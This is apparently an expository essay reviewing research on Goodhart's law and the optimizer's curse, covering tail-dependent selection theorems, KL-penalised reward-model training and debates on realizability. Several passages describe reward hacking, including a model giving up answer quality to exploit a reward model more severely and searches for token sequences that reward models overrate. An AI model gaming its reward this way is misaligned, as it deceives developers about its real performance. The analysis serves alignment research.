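| The extremes | What a score higher than any on record implies |
| The effects of acting | What happens to ability if he changes something to raise the scores |
| The reactions of others | What runners and their agents do once they know how he selects |

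In the last two rows, the coach needs the expected ability of players he has given thick soles, or of the applicants agents will send once they know his rule. An accurate description of past data is not enough to give him these figures, but with them the proof works as before. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, grants that a correct distribution defeats every type of Goodhart's law because it accounts for extreme cases and adversaries.

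A wrong prior is enough to invalidate the guarantee. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises a puzzle about very broad priors, which allow true values to be almost anything. Such a prior hardly shrinks the estimates, so the Bayesian choice and forecast nearly match the raw ones, yet only the Bayesian forecast is supposed to be free of disappointment. The answer depends on whether the true values are as spread out as the prior assumes. Suppose runners' ability has a standard deviation of 10 and the error has a standard deviation of 1. The best score among a thousand runners then averages about 32.6, and a coach who takes it literally overestimates the winner's ability by only 0.3 on average, because the runners differ so much that noise barely matters. But if the coach assumes this spread when the true standard deviation of ability is 1, he forecasts about 4.5 on average for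 a winner whose ability averages 2.3. His calculation still shows zero expected disappointment, because he averages over abilities that his runners do not have.

Ben-Haim asks where an analyst can get the distributions. Part of the answer is that an analyst with many options can learn about the prior from their scores. If the scores of a thousand runners have a variance of 2, repeated trials show that the error has a variance of 1, and ability and error are independent, then ability must have a variance of about 1. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical model to infer unknown features of the prior from the estimates. Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that he and two colleagues independently did the same in 2007 for decision trees, where an analyst makes many separate choices between two options. An executive comparing three investments has far less data from which to infer a prior.

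A hierarchical model still relies on realizability, the assumption that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that an agent smaller than its world cannot store a fully accurate model of it, so the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. Demski accepts the theorem but therefore considers its premise unrealistic.

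## How the tails of the error decide the outcome

In the normal model, a stricter threshold always raised the expected ability of the runners who passed it. That depended on how quickly large errors become rare under a normal distribution. If the coach's timer instead occasionally records an absurdly good result, most of the top scores may belong to ordinary runners whose times were wrong. We can see when this happens by following E[G | M ≥ t], the expected goal among the options that score at least t, as t grows.

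### Light and heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) proved two theorems about this limit. Both assume that the goal and the error are independent and that the goal has a finite mean.

The favourable theorem covers light-tailed errors. It requires P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) to fall to zero as t grows, so an error above t becomes increasingly unlikely to exceed t + 1. Normal errors meet this condition. When the condition holds and the goal has no upper limit, E[G | M ≥ t] grows without limit as t grows.

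The unfavourable theorem covers subexponential errors, a class slightly narrower than the heavy-tailed ones. An error is subexponential if, for two independent copies X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x grows.

A very large total is then almost always due to one of the two errors and not to both. Log-normal errors and power laws are subexponential, and so are errors whose tails shrink like e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1. The error's tail must also be heavier than the goal's by a margin: for some p > 1,

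t^p · P(G > t) / P(X > t) → 0.

Under these conditions E[G | M ≥ t] returns to E[G], the average of the unselected pool, so the strictest selection does no better than picking at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) restate both theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and use the title as the name for this outcome. The name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Here "catastrophic" means only that selection has achieved nothing, not that the result is a disaster.

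Both theorems depend on how a threshold t reweights the options. An option with goal value g passes if its error X is at least t − g, which has probability P(X ≥ t − g). The table shows how many times more likely an option with goal value 1 is to pass than one with goal value 0.

| Error | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 110 | 15,000 | over 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
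| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | 1.95 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold increasingly favours the better option. With the power law, an error of 100 is barely rarer than an error of 99, so being better by one unit hardly raises an option's chance of passing, and the group that passes looks like the original pool. Exponential errors are the borderline case and don't meet the conditions of either theorem.

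The tails also determine how a large score is most likely to arise. If goal and error are both standard normal, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from a goal value of 3 and an error of 3 than from a goal value of 0 and an error of 6. If both have densities proportional to e^(−√x), the combination of 0 and 6 is nearly three times more likely than 3 and 3. Under heavy tails, a large score is more likely to come from one huge component than from two large ones, and if the error has the heavier tail, the huge component is nearly always the error.

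The proof for heavy tails makes this precise by dividing the possible goal values into ranges. For ordinary values, the factors in the table approach 1, so selection leaves the distribution unchanged. Scores that combine a fairly large goal value with a fairly large error are rare because the error is subexponential. The remaining options have goal values close to t. Each adds about t to the sum used to compute the average, so their share must shrink faster than 1/t, which is why p has to exceed 1.

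A heavy-tailed error is harmless if the goal's tail is heavier still by the same margin. The theorem then applies with the goal and the error swapped, so at very high proxy scores the expected error returns to its average and nearly all of the score comes from the goal.

### Declining the extreme scores

The unfavourable theorem applies to a regulator who maximises the raw proxy. An example shows what changes when the regulator knows the error distribution. Let the goal be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let the error follow a power law with P(X > x) = (0.1/x)³ for x above 0.1. The error's standard deviation is then 30% of the goal's, and the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.96, so most people would call the proxy excellent. When the proxy exceeds a threshold t of at least 1.1, the expected goal is t/(2t − 1).

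| Threshold t | Share of options that pass | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 20 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

A regulator with a correct model computes the posterior mean for each score. It is 0.95 for a score of 1.1, 0.71 for a score of 2 and 0.54 for a score of 10, so this regulator chooses the option that scored 1.1 over the one that scored 10. As the pool grows, the informed regulator's expected goal rises towards 0.95, while that of a regulator who always takes the highest score falls towards 0.5. The guarantee from the previous section therefore still holds under heavy tails. The informed regulator misses only the further gain that extreme scores would have brought under lighter tails.

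If goal and error are independent, even the uninformed regulator does no worse on average by selecting on the proxy than by not selecting at all. Thomas and Kwa show that E[G | M ≥ t] is never below E[G]. For any fixed error x, passing the threshold means that G ≥ t − x, and discarding low values of G cannot lower its average. Averaging over all the errors preserves the inequality. Selecting too hard can still lose everything that milder selection had gained.

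### Weak, strong and benign

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask whether a higher proxy score still indicates a better option among options that already score highly. They compute the correlation between proxy and goal within the top fraction α of options by proxy value. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero as α shrinks, and strong if it becomes negative.

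When the goal and error are both normal, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises, but extremely slowly. For the sprinters, it drops from 0.71 in the whole population to 0.25 in the top thousandth. If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero once the threshold exceeds 1. Raising the threshold further neither increases nor decreases the expected goal, which stays at about 0.9 if the error averages 0.1.

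With a uniform goal and a power-law error, as in the example above, the correlation turns negative. If the threshold is 2, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and an option worth 1 needs at least 1. Under this power law, errors above a given level exceed it by half that level on average. The worthless options that pass therefore score 3 on average, and the best ones score 2.5. A regulator who raises the threshold discards good options faster than bad ones. The correlation can reach about −0.5 before it returns to zero.

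El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from these results that selecting a smaller fraction of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, this limit is about half of the options. The limit is too strict even for a uniform goal and a power-law error. In the example above, a regulator who followed it would select at least the top 30%, whose goal values would average at most 0.85 even with a perfect proxy. The top 5% by the actual proxy average 0.92.

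They also tried log-normal errors, which they could not analyse exactly. Their numerical results suggest that the expected goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they caution that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the expected goal must eventually return to 0.5 by Thomas and Kwa's theorem, because log-normal errors are subexponential and a uniform goal has no tail.

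The correlation between proxy and goal among the top options is a poor measure of how good those options are. For the sprinters, it falls towards zero while their expected ability keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore adds the expected value of the goal to the definitions and introduces the term "benign" for cases like this one.

| Term | Definition of 2024 | Definition of 2025 |
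|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | None given | Correlation stays positive and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | None given | Correlation falls to zero but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation falls to about zero | Expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation becomes negative | Expected goal falls to its minimum |

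The 2024 and 2025 papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. A uniformly distributed goal with a power-law error is a strong case under the 2024 definition but only a weak one under the 2025 definition, because the expected goal ends at its average rather than its minimum. When errors are independent, the 2025 strong case can hardly arise, since selection never pushes the expected goal below its average.

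### Errors that depend on the goal

The least realistic assumption so far is that the error is independent of the goal. Smiling faces are a decent sign of happy people in the world as it is, but in a world with far more pictures of faces than people, the count of smiles would be wrong, and its error would be closely related to how bad that world is. One might hope that a weaker assumption would be enough, for instance that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the goal.

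A counterexample from the online discussion of Thomas and Kwa's work rules this out. Suppose the goal G is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when G lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased for every option and exact for the best ones, so it is a better measurement than one with the noisy error everywhere. Yet the expected value of G, given that the proxy exceeds a threshold, stays bounded however high the threshold is.

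A score above a large t can arise in two ways. Either G itself exceeds t, with probability roughly e^(−t²/2), or an ordinary option receives a large error, with probability roughly e^(−t²/8). For large t the second case is far more common, and since ordinary options are worth at most 1, the expected goal cannot grow.

The person who proposed the example guessed that the limit is 0, and Kwa and colleagues repeat this in a footnote, but direct calculation gives 1. An ordinary option with goal value g needs an error of t − g to pass. Because the errors are normal, a higher g makes passing easier by a factor that grows with t, roughly e^(tg/4). The selected options therefore concentrate towards g = 1, the upper end of the noisy range. They approach it slowly and indirectly, which may explain the guess.

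| Threshold t | Expected goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

Removing the error from the best options lowers the expected goal at a threshold of 10 to 0.57. If the noisy error applied to every option independently, the expected goal would be about 2.1 and would keep growing as the threshold rose. Selection works under independence partly because excellent options are overrated as often as mediocre ones, and so can still outscore them. If an evaluator judges excellent work precisely and mediocre work erratically, the work it ranks highest will be mostly mediocre.

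Dependence between the error and the goal can also push the result below the average. In a construction by Thomas and Kwa, very bad options are equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same enormous amount. The error still averages zero, but the highest scores belong to terrible options, much like the five bad actions in Yudkowsky's example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this can happen even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value. In their worst case, only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and it is thickest for the worst options. As the threshold rises, the expected goal value falls without limit.

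The paper also includes a simulation in which nobody puts in a heavy tail by hand. A recommendation algorithm offers content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy measures the user's satisfaction on the assumption that tastes drift more slowly than they do in the goal. Over 100,000 candidate algorithms, proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest proxy value scores about 61,000 on the proxy but 986 on the goal, while another candidate scores more than 56,000 on the goal.

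Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases of dependence exactly. In one, goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c. For large t,

E[G | M > t] ≈ t · (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2c).

They assume that the goal has a larger variance than the error, find that the expected goal then grows without limit, and conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. This conclusion needs at least part of the assumption. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −t/4, so more selection makes the outcome worse. The expected goal grows only if Var(G) + c, the covariance of goal and proxy, is positive. So for jointly normal quantities, a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal in the whole population remains safe to optimise at any pressure. This result does not cover the counterexample above, because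 its goal and error are not jointly normal, even though each error is drawn from a normal distribution or is zero.

In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst options. The goal is exponential with mean 1, and the probability that an option worth g has an error above x is exp(−g((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. At a high threshold t, the expected goal is about (η/t)^(b−1). It falls towards zero, its minimum, as t rises, which is strong Goodhart in the new sense.

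For a given threshold, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, as Majka and El-Mhamdi point out, but it also means that fewer options reach the threshold. The fraction that passes is also about (η/t)^(b−1), so whatever the value of b, the top hundredth of options have an expected goal of about 0.01, and the top thousandth about 0.001. If we measure optimisation pressure by how many candidates the regulator sifts through, the thickness of the tail makes almost no difference here, and the goal falls because of the dependence.

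### A penalty for moving away

Developers of language models meet the same problem in training. They train a reward model on human judgements of answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Since the reward model makes mistakes, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y and π(y) the new one, the KL divergence is

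KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

and training maximises E[M] − β · KL(π, π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model that stays close to the original stays where the reward model is reliable.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the rewards of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence from the original model, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that divergence. Their proof takes the answers with rewards above a level t and raises their total probability from P(M > t) to c/t. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(M > t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows because, for a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

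Suppose that P(M > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. Answers with rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising this probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of answers with rewards above 100,000 to one in 10,000 instead adds the same 15 with a KL divergence of about 0.0024. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, adding 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

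Kwa and colleagues show that when the goal is light-tailed, a small KL divergence permits only a small change in the goal's expected value. A policy can therefore have an enormous average reward and a negligible penalty, yet be no better than the model it started from.

If the goal G and the error X are light-tailed and independent, optimising the proxy M = G + X under a penalty of strength β gives the same expected goal as optimising a perfect reward model under the same penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(M/β) and rescales. This multiplier is e^(G/β) times e^(X/β), and because G and X are independent, the error's factor does not affect the distribution of the goal. If G is standard normal, the expected goal is 1/β, so weakening the penalty always raises it. For heavy-tailed rewards, the multiplier has an infinite average and no best policy exists.

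The theorem for heavy tails proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, the model would first have to produce an answer that it originally gives once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on the course of training, and think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow, possibly along with real quality. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model and how severe each exploit is. Once the average reward is large, the most efficient way to raise it further is to give up some quality and make the exploits more severe.

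A bounded reward removes the problem in principle, and developers can clip or compress a heavy-tailed one. This is safe only if the goal itself is not heavy-tailed. For example, clipping the reward of a system that trades shares can make the penalty for a ruinous loss the same as for a large one.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models to find out which theorem applies in practice: a model from the OpenAssistant project with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and also used the Hill estimator. If the tail is heavy, the Hill estimate stabilises as it is calculated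 from more and more extreme scores.

The smaller model's scores were roughly normal, and so were Starling's scores for Llama's texts. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama would almost never have written it. Using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by about 0.02. The tail of these rewards was far too light for the theorem's construction, although the search covered only a small fraction of the possible texts.

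Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that real quality first rose and then fell as they optimised small reward models harder, although light tails should mean that harder optimisation keeps helping. Kwa and colleagues, who cite these experiments, suspect that errors and quality are dependent, because answers that exploit a reward model tend to be bad in other respects. If so, the favourable theorem fails in practice because its independence assumption does not hold, not because of the tails. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of this kind of training.

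Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. So they created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the goal. Under a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

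Raising scores to the eighth power does not change their order. A system that generates a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest reward would therefore keep the same answer, so the heavier tail could not have hurt it. Training on the average reward is different, because a few very large values can dominate the average. The tail of a reward directly affects this kind of training, but matters for selection only as evidence about the error.

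Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger model's score levelled off instead of collapsing when they used a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which increases more than a KL penalty when any single answer becomes much likelier. The comparison somewhat favours the new penalty, because they gave both penalties the same weight and the Rényi divergences they used are never smaller than the KL divergence. Part of the improvement may therefore come from milder optimisation.

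In a further experiment, the heavy tail arose without being added artificially. A model searched for meaningless token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates. Under a KL penalty, the rewards it obtained developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and the score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell. A reward model's scores can thus look light-tailed on ordinary text but heavy-tailed on text optimised against it, so the tail measured before training may differ from the tail on the answers that training produces.

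Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know the error's tail in advance, because nobody can write down the goal. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems and call for a limit on how far developers optimise them. The theorems support only part of this. For optimisation to cause harm by default, rather than just waste effort, the error must depend on the goal in an unfavourable way, and the papers Maier, Maier and David rely on demonstrate this only for particular constructed distributions.

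Their point about knowledge is harder to answer. Developers can measure the tail of the proxy, and a light-tailed proxy usually means a light-tailed error. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an exception, in which the proxy has no extreme values while the goal has some extremely low ones. The error then has a heavy upper tail made up of disasters that received ordinary scores, and developers could not find these by studying the scores alone.

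## When the model is only approximately correct

With power-law errors, a regulator who knew the error distribution turned down a score of 10 in favour of a score of 1.1. That choice was right only because the distribution was correct. Real regulators estimate the distribution from limited data, or guess it, so they rank their options by posterior means that are slightly wrong.

### The posterior mean as a proxy

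Ĝ_i is the correct posterior mean of option i, and H_i is the value that the regulator's model gives it. The regulator cannot compute Ĝ_i, so it maximises H_i. This makes H_i a proxy with error H_i − Ĝ_i, and choosing the highest H_i favours options that the model overrates, just as choosing the highest score favours lucky timings. The *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. The regulator could try to average over its own possible modelling errors, but the distribution it used for that would also be approximate, which creates a third level. The team doubts that further levels help, because the first model should already have contained everything the regulator knew.

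Yudkowsky makes the same objection to Smith and Winkler's remedy in Arbital's entry. The remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the noise, and a wide enough search will find any large flaw in either. He coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. Demski had once written that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He argues that a weighted average of several not-quite-right goals is also not quite right. It may withstand more optimisation pressure before it fails, but he sees no reason to expect it to fail much less badly in the end.

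Whether the model's error matters depends on where it occurs. Suppose that H_i is within ε of Ĝ_i for every option. Let k be the option with the highest H and j the one with the highest Ĝ. Then

Ĝ_k ≥ H_k − ε ≥ H_j − ε ≥ Ĝ_j − 2ε,

so the regulator loses at most 2ε by using the wrong model. A model that is nearly right everywhere is therefore safe at any pressure. But data rarely support such a strong claim. They usually show that the model is nearly right in most cases, and a regulator who searches hard doesn't choose from most cases.

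### One faulty timer in a thousand

Suppose ability and timing error are both standard normal, as for the sprinters, except that one runner in 1,000 has a faulty timer whose errors have a standard deviation of 100. The coach doesn't know that faulty timers exist, so his model halves every score and he picks the top scorer.

| Runners in the pool | Coach's average forecast | Winner's expected ability | Expected ability if the coach knows about the faulty timers |
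|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 125 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

With ten runners, the pool rarely includes a faulty timing. With 1,000 it includes one on average, and the chance that a faulty timing comes top is about 38%. With 100,000, about a hundred timings are faulty, and one of them almost certainly comes top with a score of around 250, which is almost no evidence of the runner's ability. The winner's expected ability peaks with a pool of about 250 runners, so choosing from a larger pool gives a worse winner on average.

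The coach in the last column knows that one timer in 1,000 is faulty, but not which one. He considers a score of 6.7 equally likely to have come from a good timer or a faulty one. His posterior mean peaks at 2.7 for a score of 5.8, then drops to 0.9 at a score of 7 and 0.03 at 8. So he ignores the extreme scores, and a larger pool never harms him.

The two coaches' posterior means differ by less than 0.002 for scores between −4 and 4, which make up 99% of scores. At a score of 8, they differ by almost 4.

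A third coach suspects faulty timers but believes they affect one runner in 100,000, when they actually affect one in 1,000. With 100,000 runners he gets an ability of about 1.9, much better than the ignorant coach. As the pool grows further, he settles on runners who score about 7.1. He forecasts an ability of 3.4 for them, but they average 0.7. Here a better model removes part of the damage even under unlimited pressure, which is more than Demski's argument suggests. But extra search still does harm, and the third coach loses three quarters of what a correct model would have given him.

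### Realizability and calibration

Whether the coach learns from experience that the timers are faulty depends on which hypotheses he considers. If one of them is exactly true, an assumption called realizability, Bayesian learning has a strong guarantee. Let h* be the true hypothesis and h a false one. If we average the likelihood ratio P_h(data) / P_h*(data) over the data that h* generates, the factors of P_h* cancel and the result is at most 1. So the probability that the evidence multiplies the odds of h against h* by 100 or more is at most 1%. A true hypothesis that starts with a reasonable weight is very unlikely to lose it.

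The argument does not apply when no hypothesis is true. Suppose the coach can observe past timing errors and considers only two hypotheses, that every timer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 or that they all have a standard deviation of 2. Fifty ordinary timings will usually make him all but certain of the first. Then he sees one error of 100, which is extremely improbable under both hypotheses but far less so under the second, so he becomes certain of the second. He would need nearly 12,000 ordinary timings to change his mind again, and about a dozen more faulty ones would arrive in the meantime. He therefore ends up dividing every score by five to forecast ability. An ordinary runner who scores 3 has an expected ability of 1.5, but the coach forecasts 0.6. For a score of 100, he forecasts 20 when the expected ability is about 0.01. Both hypotheses treat all runners alike, so he has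 picked the top scorer throughout, and thousands of observations have not improved his choices.

Beliefs may also never settle. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the tosses continue for ever, they will become nearly certain of each hypothesis again and again.

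Calibration, by contrast, does not require a true hypothesis. A forecaster is calibrated if the goal averages v across all the cases where it forecasts v. Demski thinks this property, more than Bayesian reasoning as such, handles regressional Goodhart. In his example, a system finds that options with a forecast above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. It lowers its estimates for all of them and then prefers options with forecasts of about 0.989. It can do this without a theory of why the high forecasts were wrong. Bayesian learners don't always correct themselves in this way, because a rule about a learner's own past forecasts is hard to express as a hypothesis about the world.

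But a system can only calibrate forecasts it has had the chance to check. If the coach measures the true ability of 200 randomly chosen runners, there is an 82% chance that none of them had a faulty timer, in which case his model will pass the test. Checking the winners works much better. A coach who repeatedly picks the best of 1,000 and then measures the winner's ability will find a faulty timing in more than a third of his first few rounds. To do this, he must be able to choose many times, observe the goal afterwards and survive his early mistakes, none of which is possible for a regulator who makes one large, irreversible choice.

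Priors face the same difficulty. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at GiveWell, argues that when uncertainty is deep, nobody can defend one prior over another, so the Bayesian remedy rests on a guess. The author's example is the mass treatment of children for intestinal worms in places where infections are light. Its high estimated value comes from a study in a place with much heavier infections and additional kinds of worm. GiveWell applied discounts for the difference, but the author doubts that anyone can choose them reliably. The author recommends favouring options that look good under several models. One critic replied that this doesn't escape the problem, since the option that passes the most models is also likely to have benefited from luck in the models. The critic also objected that a given prior is as hard to attack as to defend.

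### Extremal Goodhart

The coach's ordinary population included faulty timers, though they were rare. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases that follow a pattern hardly seen in the ordinary ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart.

In the first case, the model is insufficient. A single relation holds everywhere, but the regulator has approximated it with something simpler. Suppose a runner who trains h hours a week has an expected ability of h − h²/40. For runners who train up to eight hours, the straight line 0.8h is within 0.4 of the true value. If a coach who has seen only such runners relies on this line and looks for the person who trains most, they will forecast an ability of 24 for someone who trains 30 hours. The true figure is 7.5, because expected ability peaks at 20 hours and falls back to zero at 40.

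In the second form, the regime changes and a different relation applies, as it did for Robert Wadlow. No curve fitted to healthy people would have predicted his basketball ability, however flexible the curve or large the sample, because nobody in the data had the disorder that made him so tall.

Garrabrant's mathematical example limits the possible values of the proxy M and goal G. Suppose both are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and every point outside a circle of radius 4 centred on the origin is removed, so M² + G² can't exceed 16. This removes only about 0.3% of the population and barely changes the correlation.

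| Proxy value | Expected goal without the circle | Expected goal within the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| 3.9 | 3.12 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0 |

At moderate proxy values, the circle has no effect. At the highest possible proxy value, the circle contains only one point, and its goal value is zero. The expected goal value peaks at a proxy value of about 2.9, which one candidate in 1,200 exceeds. Choosing the candidate with the highest proxy value from a few hundred therefore works well, but searching beyond roughly a thousand lowers the expected goal value. The regulator would need many cases with proxy values above 3 to see this decline in data.

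This fall separates the extremal type from the regressional one, and a regulator who has fitted the uncut distribution will keep forecasting a rise.

Optimisation can also create the unfamiliar cases. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that training a system against a learned reward model amounts to a shift in distribution, because the system moves towards behaviour unlike the reward model's training data.

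In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst outcome. They treat the world as a point in a box, [0,1]ⁿ, and let the goal and proxy be continuous functions that each range from 0 to 1. Developers test the proxy and guarantee that it differs from the goal by more than α with probability below β. However small α and β are, some proxy passes the test, yet optimising it without limit drives the goal to its minimum. To prove this, they copy the goal and add a thin spike at the worst possible state. A thin enough spike rarely shows up in the test, and the tolerance α leaves room to lower the other peaks slightly, so that the spike is the highest point.

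In a finite world, a single error in the proxy can lead a strong optimiser to the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four possible states. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a collision, 0. If a proxy values the collision at 1 and the other three states correctly, a strong optimiser will choose the collision.

These theorems prove that such proxies exist but don't show that training produces them. Cross and colleagues concede that the spiked proxy is not natural, and that estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training could yield. The spike is also hard to find by chance. If a regulator draws N candidates from the distribution used in the test, the probability that any of them falls in the region of large disagreement is below N · β. With β at one in a million,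 the best of a thousand candidates is almost certainly outside that region. The danger comes from searches that sample far more candidates than the test did, or that construct candidates instead of sampling them.

### Armstrong's defence and Demski's answer

If the model cannot be exactly right, perhaps it is enough for the right goal to have a reasonable weight among the candidates. Demski replies that a weight sets the rate at which the optimiser trades one goal against another and does not reserve any share of the outcome. Let every candidate goal range from 0 to 1, give the right goal weight w, and suppose that some option satisfies it completely. That option is worth at least w, so the chosen option must be worth at least w too. If the chosen option gives the right goal a value u, the other goals add at most 1 − w, and therefore

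w · u + (1 − w) ≥ w, so u ≥ 2 − 1/w.

A weight of 0.9 on the right goal guarantees 89% of its maximum, and a weight of 0.6 guarantees a third. At one half or below there is no guarantee, and the optimiser may reduce the right goal to zero because doing so increases the scores on all the others. Demski grants that this is the worst case. Plausible candidates will tend to overlap, since each had to fit the same evidence about what people want.

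Replying in the comments on Demski's post, Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary, but said that in his own research he defines the right goal as the output of a construction process applied to human preferences. The right goal is then among the candidates by definition, if the set is large enough. The system also doesn't need to foresee every future problem, as long as it would recognise a problem when it met one. Armstrong added that the threshold of one half applies only if the goal is roughly linear in resources. If value falls steeply when a key feature is lost, an optimiser that accounts for this will avoid losing any feature that might be key.

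In the square-root example from the discussion of candidate goals, a goal with a probability of 0.1 gets 1.2% of the resources, whereas it would get nothing under linear returns. That share is enough to achieve 11% of the goal's maximum, so the loss is limited but still large.

Armstrong's 2018 post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives a more extreme example. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 features of the world. It knows five features that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Returns diminish, so investing 200 in a feature raises it to about 14. If the agent maximises the average of the five known features, it puts 200 into each and ignores everything else. If it maximises the expected average of all 105 features that matter, it spreads its budget more widely but neglects a few that are unusually expensive.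 Armstrong then defines the goal as the lowest value among the 105. Once there are 40 expensive features, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent has to protect all 1,005.

This protection sacrifices value. Even if no feature needed an unusually large share of the budget, dividing it evenly would leave each at about 1. The protection also depends on the list of features, and Armstrong admits that somebody would have to supply the 1,000 candidates. He also admits assuming that more of each feature is never bad. A commenter objected that the method ignores changes of regime, in which actions alter how the known features behave. Armstrong replied that an agent that expects such changes, and includes them in its calculation, will become more cautious. That is true, but only if the agent's hypotheses include the change.

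In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong later sorted features into those that people would trade against each other, those that are necessary for anything else to have value (such as the existence of conscious minds), and those that are disastrous below zero (such as an excess of suffering). A rough estimate of how many features in a group matter does little harm, because it only rescales part of the goal. But treating a necessary feature as tradable brings back the Goodhart effect, just as omitting it would.

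Cross and colleagues reach a similar result for proxies that include every feature people value but weight those features differently than people do. The best outcome under such a proxy always lies on the frontier where one feature can rise only if another falls, but it can lie anywhere on that frontier. A restaurant's purchasing system that gives weight to both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Armstrong had noted that the shape of the frontier matters. If it is well rounded, a small error in the weights moves the outcome a little, whereas on a flat frontier the same error can move it from one end to the other.

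Demski was not persuaded that the right goal must be on the list of candidates. He doubted that people have an exact goal, and preferred methods that work without a true hypothesis to ones that need an enormous set of candidates. He was also reluctant to assume anything about resources, and hoped instead to use the overlap between candidates that generalise the same data, though he thought this was not quite enough.

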